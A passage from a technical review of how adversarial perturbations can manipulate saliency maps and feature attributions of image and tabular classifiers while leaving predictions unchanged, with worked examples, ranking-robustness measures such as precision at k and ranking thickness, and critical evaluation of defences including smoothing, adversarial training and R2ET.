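ReLU networks present an obstacle. They are made of linear pieces, so within each piece the gradient is constant and a small step does not change it, which leaves the search without a direction. The usual solution is to replace each ReLU with a smooth curve,

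softplus_β(t) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βt)),

which comes closer to the ReLU as β grows. The adversary searches on the smooth copy and then tests the finished image on the original network.

Keeping only the class is a loose constraint. A refusal with a score of 0.9 could become a refusal with a score of 0.55. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set a stricter task. They chose a target map t in advance and looked for an input x′ close to x that minimises

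‖e(x′) − t‖² + γ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²,

where f is the full list of class outputs. The second term keeps the network's confidence in every class nearly the same, and γ sets how much weight that term gets.

### How a gradient turns while the prediction stays flat

A two-variable example shows why these problems have solutions. Suppose a bank's refusal score is the larger of two warning signs, f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), which a small ReLU network can compute as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). An applicant at (1, 0.99) has a score of 1 and a gradient of (1, 0), so the explanation attributes the score only to the first sign. An applicant at (0.99, 1) also has a score of 1, but the gradient is (0, 1), so the explanation attributes the score only to the second sign. Changing each sign by 0.01 therefore switches the explanation from one sign to the other without changing the score.

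On a graph of the two signs, the inputs that score exactly 1 form a line with a right-angled corner at (1, 1). The gradient is always perpendicular to that line, so it turns by 90 degrees at the corner. Replacing the ReLU with softplus rounds the corner off:

| Version of the model | Gradient at (1, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1) | Change in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
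| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 0.84 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.5025, 0.4975) | (0.4975, 0.5025) | 0.01 |

The last column gives the distance between the two gradients after scaling each to length 1. The order of the two features flips in every row, even where the scores hardly change.

For a smooth model with d features, two approximations describe a small step δ:

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · δ,

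∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ H δ,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. To keep the output steady, δ has to be perpendicular to the gradient, which rules out one direction out of d. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so 150,527 independent directions remain, and the adversary picks one in which Hδ is large. High curvature therefore makes an explanation easy to manipulate even if the prediction is stable.

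Dombrowski and colleagues turned this into a bound for softplus networks. Take two nearby inputs p and q with the same output, and let n be the gradient scaled to length 1. If the gradient's length stays above some minimum in the neighbourhood, then

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · L(p, q) ≤ β C · L(p, q).

Here L(p, q) is the length of the shortest path from p to q through inputs with that same output, λ_max is the maximum curvature of the surface those inputs form, and C depends on the weights. The path can be much longer than the straight line between the two inputs, so two nearly identical images can have very different explanations even where the curvature is moderate. In the two-variable example, the curvature at the corner is β/√2. With β = 1, the bound is 0.01, which matches the actual change. With β = 1,000, it exceeds 10, which is no constraint because two vectors of length 1 are never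 more than 2 apart. This kind of bound can show that an explanation is stable, but not that it is unstable. For a ReLU network, β is effectively infinite, so the bound cannot show stability either.

Ghorbani and colleagues add that the number of features matters too. In the simple model f(x) = g(w · x), an adversary who shifts every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes each entry of the gradient by the same proportion,

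ε ‖w‖₁ g″(w · x) / g′(w · x).

If the squared weights sum to 1, ‖w‖₁ can be as large as √d, or about 388 for the photograph above, so many invisible changes can add up to a large one. But the example does not quite fit the problem Ghorbani and colleagues study. The step changes the prediction, and it changes all the scores by the same factor, so their attributions, whose scores are rescaled to sum to 1, stay exactly the same. They analyse a two-layer network because a model needs more than one layer before its gradient can change direction.

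### Attacks on image classifiers

Ghorbani and colleagues tested their attacks on 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, had labelled correctly. They explained the predictions with plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. In one case, a perturbation within a budget of 8 moved the focus of the heat map from a trailer truck to the cloud above it, while the network still classified the image as a trailer truck. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three to attack.

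When Ghorbani and colleagues added noise by randomly raising or lowering every pixel's value by 8, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, with all three methods. The optimised attacks did far more damage. But the overlap figure for noise overstates what a viewer would notice, because the maps kept their overall shape. The researchers found that movement of the map's centre matched visible change better than the overlap did.

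They also report that attributions were harder to distort for the smaller CIFAR-10 images, which agrees with the argument about the number of features. This is only weak support, because they used a different network for those images.

Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an adversary can largely choose what a heat map looks like. For each of six attribution methods, they attacked 100 photographs on VGG-16, an older and larger classifier, using the heat maps of unrelated photographs as targets. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets. Every classification stayed the same, and the typical change in the list of class outputs was around 0.001. In another demonstration, they made the heat map spell out that it had been manipulated. The attack also worked on three other architectures. Three of the six methods pass relevance scores back through the network by their own rules instead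 of using the plain gradient or an average of gradients. The bound does not cover those methods, so the experiments are the only evidence about them.

All of these attacks need access to the model's internals. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, describe one that needs only the predictions and explanations that the system returns. The adversary submits an image and notes the class that came second. She takes another picture that the model assigns to that class with high confidence, asks for its explanation, and finds the pixel values with the highest positive scores. She then blends those values into the original image,

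new value = (1 − α) · original value + α · value from the other picture,

and leaves the rest alone. The attack takes a single step and involves no optimisation.

Pesce and colleagues tested their attack on ImageNet photographs with ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The attack changed the explanations more than Gaussian noise of comparable strength did, and was more effective on the transformer. However, random noise is an easy baseline for a designed attack to beat. The study also measures the total absolute change in the scores, which would count a uniform rescaling of the map as a change even though the viewer would see the same picture. The values of α ran from 0.03, which lets a pixel value move by up to about 8 out of 255, as in the earlier attacks, to 0.15, which lets it move by 38. Pesce and colleagues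 accept that their stronger settings are quite visible. The results show that an adversary doesn't need the weights to distort an explanation, but are less informative about how far she can distort one without being noticed.

### Methods that do not use gradients

An adversary can also distort occlusion scores, eᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x without i), while keeping the prediction f(x) fixed. She can change the second term because it is the model's output for an input that she never submits and nobody checks.

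The model's slope, rather than its curvature, limits how much an attacker who perturbs the input can change occlusion scores and Shapley values. If the output changes by at most L times as much as the input, then a perturbation of size s that leaves the prediction fixed changes an occlusion score by at most Ls. The limit for Shapley values, which average many such differences, is at most twice that. In the two-variable example, with removal meaning a value of zero, the occlusion scores are (0.01, 0) at (1, 0.99) and (0, 0.01) at (0.99, 1). Each score changes by only 0.01, whereas each gradient entry changes by 1. This protection is weaker than it looks, because scaling the scores to sum to 1 before displaying them turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1). L can also be very large for a network whose predictions small perturbations can overturn.

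In *SAFARI*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues conclude from tests on 100 handwritten digits that explanation methods based on perturbing the input also lack robustness. They attacked explanations with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 1,000 perturbed images and recombines and mutates them over 500 rounds, favouring those that change the explanation most. The algorithm needs only the outputs, so it also works on methods that have no usable derivative. These include LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on samples around the input, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values.

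### Worst-case and average change

An adversary looks for the most damaging perturbation, while a faulty scanner or a compressed file produces one at random. This calls for two measures of the same explanation:

worst case = the largest D( e(x), e(x + δ) ) over all δ within the budget,

average case = the mean of D( e(x), e(x + δ) ) over random δ within the budget.

Huang and colleagues replaced the average with the probability that a random perturbation leaves the class unchanged but lowers the correlation between the new heat map and the old one to less than 0.4. This event is usually too rare to count directly, so they split it into a chain of less rare events, in which the explanation changes a little more at each stage, and multiplied the conditional probabilities. For example, five stages, each with a probability of one in ten, give an overall probability of one in 100,000. For the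 digits, this method took 15,000 samples, while direct counting would need 11 million for the same precision.

The two measures gave very different results for the same networks. After ordinary training, the worst perturbation the search found reduced the correlation to 0.06 on handwritten digits, 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.08 on celebrity faces. A random perturbation typically had about a one in 50 chance of reducing it below 0.4 on the digits, one in 120 million on CIFAR-10 and one in two billion on the faces. A tester who tried a million random perturbations on a CIFAR-10 picture would probably call its explanation stable, although an adversary could replace it almost entirely.

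Random sampling is also a poor way to estimate the worst case. On CIFAR-10, with half a million samples for each method, random sampling found a largest change of 39 by one common measure, while the genetic algorithm found 328. Even 328 is only a lower bound, because a genetic algorithm is not guaranteed to find the maximum.

Huang and colleagues also studied the opposite attack, in which the adversary changes the prediction but keeps the explanation. On the same ordinary networks, they found misclassified images whose heat maps had correlations of 0.85 to 0.93 with the originals. A familiar-looking heat map is therefore no evidence that the input is untouched. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients were the most resistant to attacks that changed the map, but were vulnerable to attacks that preserved it. Huang and colleagues think this is because integrated gradients average over many points,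 which makes the map hard to change.

Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, compared attacks with ordinary image corruption (reduced contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise) on images of skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. Their attack had a budget of 2 out of 255. The figures below are for skin lesions and use a structural similarity score that equals 1 when two heat maps are identical. Grad-CAM++ is a later version of Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and AttnLRP is a method for transformers.

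| Method and network | Reduced contrast | JPEG | Speckle | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++, ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad, ResNet-50 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP, ViT | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

For ResNet-50, a hospital worried about its scanners would choose Grad-CAM++ over SmoothGrad, while one worried about fraud would choose SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's scores barely vary from column to column, and its random sampling may produce much of the difference they measure. If so, two runs on the same image would also disagree, but Repetto and colleagues do not report that comparison.

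The results for AttnLRP cannot reflect a true worst case at the same budget, because the worst perturbation of a given size does at least as much harm as an average one. Either the ordinary corruptions were larger than the attack, which is possible because the study did not match their sizes, or the attack missed the most damaging perturbation. JPEG compression and speckle noise also reduced the networks' accuracy, so some of the change in those columns probably comes from changed predictions. Reduced contrast is the fairest comparison because it barely affected accuracy.

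### Defences and what they cost

The easiest defence is to smooth the explanation without changing the model. SmoothGrad does this. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed another method, β-smoothing, which calculates the explanation on a copy of the network that replaces every ReLU with softplus and sets β to about 1. The original network still makes the predictions. They prove that, for a network with one layer, SmoothGrad with the right kind of noise gives the same result as β-smoothing. This is because the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, and averaging that jump over random shifts produces a gradual rise, which is the slope of softplus. In deeper networks, they found only that the two methods' explanations looked similar.

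SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50 passes through the network, while β-smoothing takes one. Both could recover the original map from a manipulated image, and they were still harder to manipulate than the unsmoothed methods when the attack targeted the smoothed explanation. But smoothing makes the explanation less faithful. For the applicant at (1, 0.99), smoothing with β = 1 gives the two warning signs almost equal scores, although the bank's model responds only to the first.

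Other defences smooth the model during training, so that the explanation and the prediction still come from the same network. Huang and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 by adding a penalty on the Hessian to the training objective. The penalty reduced the probability of a random misinterpretation from one in 120 million to practically nothing, but raised the worst-case correlation only from 0.02 to 0.08. So a defence can remove nearly all accidental failures and still give almost no protection against an adversary. Penalising the size of the gradient instead did not improve the worst case on CIFAR-10.

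Adversarial training teaches the network to correctly classify inputs that have been perturbed to cause the largest errors. Although it targets predictions, it improved explanations more than any of the penalties did, raising the worst-case correlation to 0.21 on digits, 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on faces. Huang and colleagues report that it also reduced accuracy. They call two explanations inconsistent when their correlation is below 0.4, and of the twelve defended networks they tested, only the adversarially trained one for faces exceeded that level.

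In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (May 2026) make explanations more robust by raising the learning rate, which sets how far training moves the weights at each step. This defence requires almost no extra computation. Large steps overshoot solutions where the training error rises steeply, so training can settle only where the error stays fairly flat as the weights change. The error then tends to be flat as the input changes too, because the first layer multiplies inputs by weights and a small change to either has a similar effect. They prove that a higher learning rate leads, on average, to lower input curvature. The proof assumes that training is stable and close to its end point, and that a certain ratio of signal to noise in the layers does not fall as the rate rises.

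They compared this with five other defences on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Sensitivity in the table is the largest change in the gradient's direction that their attack found, minus a penalty for changing the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, a sensitivity of 0.61 means the gradient turned by about 36 degrees, and 0.10 means it turned by about 6.

| Defence | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT accuracy | ViT sensitivity | Training cost |
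|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 | Ordinary |
| Softplus from the start of training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 | Ordinary |
| Softplus swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 | Ordinary |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 | About 4 times |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 | Extra forward and backward pass |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 | Extra forward and backward pass |
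| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 | Ordinary |

Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for flat solutions directly, by training the network to perform well even after the worst small change to its weights.

The high learning rate comes close to the best result in every column without extra computation. Switching to softplus after training gives the lowest sensitivity, but it reduces ResNet-50's accuracy to chance on ten classes. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid that loss by keeping the original network for predictions. But if the smoothed copy can no longer classify images, its gradient is doubtful as an explanation of the original network.

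These results need caution. The undefended ResNet-50's sensitivity varied widely, with a spread of 0.5 around its average of 0.61, and the transformer had little sensitivity to remove. A higher learning rate also raised ResNet-50's accuracy by six points, which suggests that the undefended network's rate was not well tuned, so a practitioner who tunes for accuracy may already have part of the benefit. The attack may also be too weak. Mehrpanah and colleagues explain the logarithm of the predicted probability, whose second derivatives are not zero even in a ReLU network, so they search without the softplus copy. But those derivatives don't reflect the corners between the network's linear pieces, where the gradient changes most sharply, so the search may miss them. Finally, they trained every network from scratch on a small dataset and have not yet tested large datasets or pretrained transformers.

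The gains often do not extend to attention maps, which many people use to explain transformers. Attention weights normally pass through a softmax, a function that makes them positive and makes them sum to 1. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the more these weights can concentrate on a few positions, the more an adversary can change them. A high learning rate allows more concentration, so the training that steadies the gradients can make the attention maps easier to manipulate. Replacing the softmax with a function that doesn't force the weights to sum to 1 restored the benefit, though the result depended heavily on which function they chose. The replacement also makes existing pretrained weights unusable, so a transformer already in service would need retraining.

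## Ranking robustness: keeping the most important features in place

### Distance and order come apart

Ranking robustness is how well the order of the features, or membership of the top-k set, survives small changes to the input. Attacking or defending an attribution requires a measure of how much two attributions differ, and many studies use the l2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the scores. But a person who reads only the top of the list will notice a change in the order more readily than a change in the sizes of the scores.

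Suppose a bank explains a refusal with five scores, and two slightly altered applications get the other explanations in this table:

| Explanation | Income | Savings | Education | Debt | Age | l2 distance | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | Income, savings, education |
| Top three doubled | 1.80 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.19 | Income, savings, education |
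| Two scores nudged | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.085 | Income, savings, debt |

Doubling the top three scores moves the explanation 14 times as far as slightly changing two scores. Yet the doubling would not alter a letter that lists the top three features as reasons, while the small change would replace education with debt in that letter. Rescaling every explanation to sum to 1 shrinks the distances to 0.090 for the doubling and 0.034 for the small change, so the doubling still moves the explanation farther.

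Chen and colleagues give a similar example with two altered images. One explanation is at a distance of 0.10 from the original and keeps 92 per cent of the original's top 50 pixels, while the other is only 0.07 away but keeps 36 per cent.

Order can also mislead, because a lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 0.5 in a ranking. Education and debt had nearly equal scores from the start, so a reader who saw the scores in a bar chart would learn little from the swap.

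### Measures of order

The usual measure is precision at k. If T is the original top-k set and T′ is the new one, then

P@k = |T ∩ T′| / k.

Two older statistics compare whole rankings. Spearman's correlation uses the change rᵢ in each feature's rank,

ρ = 1 − 6 (r₁² + … + r_d²) / (d(d² − 1)),

and Kendall's correlation counts pairs of features,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

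Both equal 1 for identical rankings and average 0 for random ones. Four changes to the loan explanation show how they differ from P@k:

| Change to the ranking | P@3 | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second swap | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Third and fourth swap | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Fourth and fifth swap | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| First drops to last | 0.67 | 0 | 0.2 |

The correlations weight a swap at the bottom of the list the same as a swap at the top. P@3 changes only when a feature enters or leaves the top three, so it gives the same score when education and debt trade places as when the main reason falls to the bottom.

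P@k also has a chance level, which depends on k and the number of features, n. If the new explanation's top k features were random, the expected overlap would be k/n. This is 50 per cent for the top 8 of 16 features and 6 per cent for the top 50 of 784 pixels.

### When a change of features is harmless

If a heat map marks a one-pixel-wide vertical line and the map for an altered image marks the column next to it, P@k falls to zero, though hardly any viewer could tell the two maps apart. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that P@k and both correlations overstate how fragile image explanations are for this reason, and that these metrics can make random noise look as damaging as a designed attack.

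They propose measures that allow for small shifts. Let N(T) be all the pixels within w rows and w columns of some pixel in T. Then

local precision = |T ∩ N(T′)| / k,

local recall = |T′ ∩ N(T)| / k.

With w = 0, both measures equal P@k. For the rank correlations, each pixel's score is first replaced with the average over its window. In one attacked photograph of a flower, only 14 per cent of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000, but local precision was 0.37 with w = 1 and 0.62 with w = 2. On handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, increasing w from 0 to 1 raised the average from about 0.4 to more than 0.9.

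Kamath and colleagues also change how the top pixels are chosen. Their procedure takes the highest-scoring pixel, excludes its neighbours, takes the highest remaining pixel, and repeats this until it has k pixels. This spreads the explanation over several parts of the object, and they argue that an explanation concentrated in one small region is easier to attack. On the flower photograph, the spread-out pixels with w = 2 had a local recall of 0.95.

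Scores on these measures should be compared with their own chance level, which is much higher than the 2 per cent for plain overlap. If 1,000 pixels are chosen at random from a 224-by-224-pixel image, about 62 per cent of the original top pixels will have at least one of them within three rows and columns. When Kamath and colleagues added random noise to ImageNet photographs, allowing shifts of three pixels raised the score for plain gradients from 0.38 to 0.79 and the score for integrated gradients from 0.26 to 0.71. Much of that rise could come from the larger area that counts as a match, and spreading the pixels out enlarges that area further.

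They also surveyed people, showing them a photograph with its original map and the map for a noisy or attacked copy. By their count, 70 per cent of the answers agreed with local precision and 30 per cent with P@k. But the 70 per cent includes answers from people who saw that the maps differed and could relate both to the picture, and from people who preferred the altered map. Only the answers from people who saw no difference support the claim that the change was invisible.

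Kamath and colleagues redesigned an existing attack to reduce local precision, but the new version did less damage than the original, even when measured by local precision. They conclude that such attacks are hard to build. The result also shows that their redesigned attack was not the strongest possible, since the original reduced local precision more.

The same problem arises in text, where an attack typically replaces words with synonyms and a strict comparison counts each synonym as a new feature. *Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025) gives the example of a patient who writes that she feels "really sick" and is "worried", which the attack changes to "real sickly" and "alarmed". The two explanations list seven words each and share four, so their Jaccard index, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words, is 0.4. Burger gives each replaced word partial credit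 based on its similarity to the original, which raises the index to 0.64.

Burger counted an attack as successful if it brought the similarity below a threshold between 30 and 60 per cent. Partial credit based on word embeddings, which represent words as vectors and measure similarity by the angle between them, lowered the average success rate by the Jaccard index from 54 to 1 per cent on short tweets and from 64 to 8 per cent on descriptions of symptoms. With a thesaurus instead, the rates fell only to 34 and 28 per cent. Burger considers the choice between embeddings and a thesaurus fairly unimportant, but it makes a large difference to the success rates by this index.

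The attacks were also designed to beat the original measures, and Burger applied the partial credit only afterwards. This probably overstates the benefit of the correction, since an adversary who knew about the correction would look for changes that still count under it. Burger argues instead that it understates the benefit.

Rank-biased overlap averages the overlap of the first word, the first two words, the first three and so on, with the most weight on the shortest lists. Results with this measure barely changed under the correction. With the heaviest emphasis on the top ranks, the success rates fell from 30 to 27 per cent and from 18 to 17 per cent. Burger considers the measure a strong candidate because it has no sharp cutoff at k. He finds Kendall's measure poorly suited, but his formula for it counts positions that hold different words, not pairs in reversed order. In the patient example,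 his formula gives a similarity of 0, whereas Kendall's correlation for the four shared words is 0.67.

Neither correction helps with the loan explanation, because education and debt are not neighbouring pixels or synonyms. An applicant who wants to improve her chances would do different things about each.

### Ranking thickness

P@k compares an explanation with one altered version of it. Chen and colleagues wanted a measure that covers a whole neighbourhood of the input and that a network can learn to improve. They start from the gap between two features,

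h(x, i, j) = eᵢ(x) − eⱼ(x),

where i ranks above j at the original input. The order flips when the gap becomes negative. Pairwise ranking thickness is the average gap along straight lines from x to nearby inputs x′:

Θ(i, j) = average over x′ of ∫₀¹ h(x + t(x′ − x), i, j) dt.

The nearby inputs can be random or produced by an attack. Top-k thickness averages Θ(i, j) over all k(n − k) pairs that combine a feature in the top k with one outside it, so the order within the top k doesn't affect it. The justification is that people attend only to the top features, but there is little direct evidence for this.

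In earlier versions, Chen and colleagues first defined thickness as the proportion of each line on which the order holds. Training cannot use this proportion directly, because a small change in the network's weights usually leaves it the same or makes it jump. They replaced it with the average gap, which changes smoothly but can stay positive even when the order reverses on part of the line. If the gap falls steadily from 0.5 to −0.1 along a line, its average is 0.2, although the order is reversed over the last sixth. Multiplying all the scores by ten also makes the average gap ten times larger without making the order any more stable.

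### A radius within which no pair can flip

A stronger result gives a distance that an adversary has to cover before any order can change. Take gradient explanations, and let Hᵢ be row i of the Hessian, which holds the rates at which the score eᵢ changes with each input. Moving from x to x + δ changes the gap by

h(x + δ, i, j) − h(x, i, j) = ∫₀¹ (Hᵢ(x + tδ) − Hⱼ(x + tδ)) · δ dt.

A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. If M is the largest value of ‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖ in the neighbourhood, the gap can therefore shrink by at most M‖δ‖. It stays positive as long as

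‖δ‖ < h(x, i, j) / M.

The whole ranking stays the same within a radius equal to the smallest such ratio over all pairs of features. If only the top-k set needs to stay the same, the radius is the smallest ratio over pairs with one feature in the set and one outside it. Chen and colleagues adapted the proof from Hein and Andriushchenko's result on the robustness of predictions.

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ shows the calculation. Its gradient is (x₂, x₁), so at the input (1.0, 1.1) the scores are (1.1, 1.0) and the gap is 0.1. The rows of the Hessian are (0, 1) and (1, 0) everywhere. Their difference has length √2, and the radius is

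0.1 / √2 = 0.0707.

The nearest input where the two scores tie is (1.05, 1.05), which is √(0.05² + 0.05²), also 0.0707, away from (1.0, 1.1). The certificate is exact here because the gap between the scores changes at a constant rate. Just past the tie, the second feature has the higher score, though the output is still close to 1.1. This calculation does not show whether the explanation is wrong to change there.

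In most models the rate varies, and the certificate then becomes cautious. The bank model max(x₁, x₂) that served to explain curvature has a tie wherever x₁ = x₂, which is 0.0071 from the applicant at (1, 0.99). The table gives the certified radius for that applicant under different amounts of smoothing:

| Version of the model | Gap | Largest row difference | Certified radius | Actual distance to the tie |
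|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.005 | 0.71 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 0.46 | 71 | 0.0065 | 0.0071 |
| Softplus, β = 1,000 | 1.00 | 707 | 0.0014 | 0.0071 |
| ReLU | 1 | Undefined at the corner | None | 0.0071 |

Neither a wide gap nor low curvature is enough on its own to protect the order. The gap grows 200-fold down the table while the adversary's task stays the same, and the version with the lowest curvature has the narrowest gap.

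The last row shows a limit of the certificate, whose proof requires a gradient without jumps. Away from the corner, the ReLU model's Hessian is zero, so the formula would give an infinite radius there, but a step of 0.0071 reaches the corner and any further step flips the order. Chen and colleagues say that the certificate rules out all attacks, but their basic network uses ReLU units, and their training method changes only the objective. Their evidence for the trained networks therefore comes from testing them against attacks.

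### Training for wide gaps and low curvature

Chen and colleagues turned these ideas into a training method called R2ET (robust ranking explanation via thickness). Calculating thickness during training would take many passes through the network for each example, so they derived a cheaper lower bound. For inputs within a distance ε,

Θ(i, j) ≥ h(x, i, j) − (ε/2) ‖Hᵢ(x) − Hⱼ(x)‖.

For x₁x₂ with ε = 0.0707, the right-hand side is 0.05, which is the average gap on the way to the tie. In general, the bound is approximate because the derivation treats the scores as changing at a constant rate near x.

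R2ET raises the bound from both sides. It trains the network to minimise

classification loss − λ₁ · (sum of h(x, i, j) over pairs that cross the border of the top k) + λ₂ ‖H(x)‖,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term. The first added term widens the gaps and the second reduces the curvature. Setting λ₁ to zero leaves the curvature penalty of earlier defences, which the bound shows to be insufficient, since a flat model with nearly tied features still has little thickness. The two terms cost two extra backward passes per example, whereas adversarial training may search for 40 steps to find each perturbation.

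There is no known correct ranking of features for R2ET to preserve, so at each training step it tries to preserve the ranking from the previous step. If the network is already trained, R2ET can preserve that network's ranking during brief retraining. Either way, it reinforces the network's own ranking, whether or not that ranking reflects a good reason for the prediction.

Chen and colleagues also test a variant that drops the curvature term. Another variant compares only k pairs of features with small gaps near the border, because a feature far down the list is unlikely to reach the top.

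Chen and colleagues report that training directly on the certified radius is unstable and hardly converges, because of the second derivatives in its denominator. In a later test, they retrained an ordinary trained network for at most ten passes through the data. Training on the radius then kept 93, 100 and 87 per cent of the top 8 features on three tabular datasets, compared with 93, 86 and 85 per cent for R2ET. Widening the gaps without penalising curvature did at least as well as either, with 100, 100 and 98 per cent.

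### The claimed equivalence to adversarial training

Adversarial training for explanations searches for the perturbation that most harms the ranking. Chen and colleagues state that R2ET solves an equivalent problem without this search, but their proof falls short of that claim in three ways.

First, the proof replaces each score eᵢ(x + δ) with the linear approximation eᵢ(x) + Hᵢ(x) · δ and treats the two as equal. The approximation is exact for x₁x₂ but can be badly wrong for a network whose curvature changes within the budget.

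The proof also assumes an adversary who can alter the input separately for each feature but must divide the budget among the alterations. A real adversary submits a single altered input, which changes all the scores together. For the function x₁x₂ at (1.0, 1.1), a real adversary with a budget of 0.0707 can close the gap of 0.1 between the two features' scores. The proof's adversary can reduce it only to 0.029, so a network that is safe from the proof's adversary may not be safe from a real one.

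Finally, the penalty at the end of the proof is ε times the largest weighted length of a single Hessian row, whereas R2ET penalises the norm of the whole Hessian, with a weight that the user chooses. The two quantities tend to increase and decrease together, but minimising one does not generally minimise the other. The proof shows that R2ET is similar to adversarial training, which is a reason to try it, but does not show that it gives the same protection.

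### R2ET against attacks

Chen and colleagues compared R2ET and its variants with other defences on eight datasets. Adult, Bank and COMPAS are tabular datasets on income, bank marketing and reoffending. MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain small images, ROCT contains retinal scans, and ADHD and BP contain brain networks. For ROCT, the features are 512 internal units of the neural network instead of pixels.

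The researchers used a distance attack, which increases the l2 distance between the old and new explanations, and a ranking attack, which reduces the sum of the gaps between features inside and outside the top k. The table gives P@k in per cent, with k = 8 for the tabular data and k = 50 for the rest. The last three columns show results for the ranking attack.

| Data | Chance | Ordinary network, distance attack | Ordinary network, ranking attack | R2ET | Best R2ET variant | Best other defence |
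|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 29 | 87.7 | 87.6 | 92.1 | 97.5 | 97.4 |
| Bank | 44 | 94.0 | 83.0 | 80.4 | 100.0 | 95.4 |
| COMPAS | 50 | 99.7 | 84.2 | 92.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| MNIST | 6 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 68.3 | 66.5 | 75.0 | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| ROCT | 10 | 77.7 | 71.9 | 79.3 | 79.4 | 78.9 |
| ADHD | 1 | 81.1 | 45.5 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 59.4 |
| BP | 2 | 88.9 | 69.4 | 71.5 | 73.8 | 75.0 |

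On ordinary networks, the ranking attack displaced more of the top features than the distance attack did on every dataset, though the difference on Adult was tiny. The difference was largest on ADHD, where the explanation kept 81 per cent of its top features under the distance attack but 46 per cent under the ranking attack, so testing with the distance attack alone would have overstated its robustness. This supports the argument that distance is the wrong target for an adversary who cares about order. Chen and colleagues also say that more than half of their models kept at least 90 per cent under the distance attack, but their table shows this for only 31 of 78.

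On the retinal scans, the pattern reversed for networks with a defence, and the distance attack did more damage than the ranking attack in all eight cases. It brought R2ET down to 70.9 per cent, below the ordinary network's result under either attack. A fair test therefore has to use both attacks and report the worse result.

The full version of R2ET beat every other defence on MNIST, ROCT and ADHD, but lost to at least one on the other five datasets. On Bank it did worse than no defence. Replacing ReLU with softplus beat it on all three tabular datasets. The best of R2ET's four variants did better, but choosing it after seeing the results favours R2ET. Even then, softplus won on COMPAS by a statistically significant margin, and a plain curvature penalty scored higher on BP. Chen and colleagues set the BP result aside because the penalised network predicted less accurately.

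They were less strict about their largest win, on ADHD, where R2ET reduced the AUC from 0.77 to 0.72, a larger loss than the curvature penalty's on BP. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. The ordinary network's AUC on Bank is only 0.64, so the variant that kept 100 per cent of its top features there gives very stable explanations of a weak model.

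The comparison with adversarial training is also limited because Chen and colleagues used a fast version, with about the same running time as R2ET, and not the slower versions that take many search steps. On Adult, the fast version kept only 68.4 per cent of the top features, less than the ordinary network did.

The attacks on tabular data may not be small. Chen and colleagues allow an adversary 1,000 steps of 0.001 each, so an input can move a total distance of 1. These datasets include categories coded as 0 or 1, where a distance of 1 is the full difference between no and yes, and a value such as 0.4 doesn't describe a real applicant.

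Results for smaller k matter more to a reader who looks at only a few features. With k = 2 on COMPAS, R2ET kept 79 per cent of the top features under the ranking attack, while weight decay, an ordinary penalty on large weights, kept 100 per cent. On MNIST, the ordinary network lost about 5 of its top 10 pixels and 20 of its top 50. The gaps between importance scores get narrower further down the list, so more features are at risk, but the attacker has to displace all of them with the same budget.

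R2ET trains on plain gradients, and Chen and colleagues tested whether the benefit carries over to other explanation methods. On MNIST, it kept 89 per cent of the top pixels for SmoothGrad and 90 per cent for integrated gradients, compared with 68 and 83 per cent for the ordinary network. On Adult, however, integrated gradients became easier to attack, with R2ET keeping 54 per cent of the top features compared with 72 per cent for the ordinary network.

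### Does thickness predict how hard an explanation is to attack?

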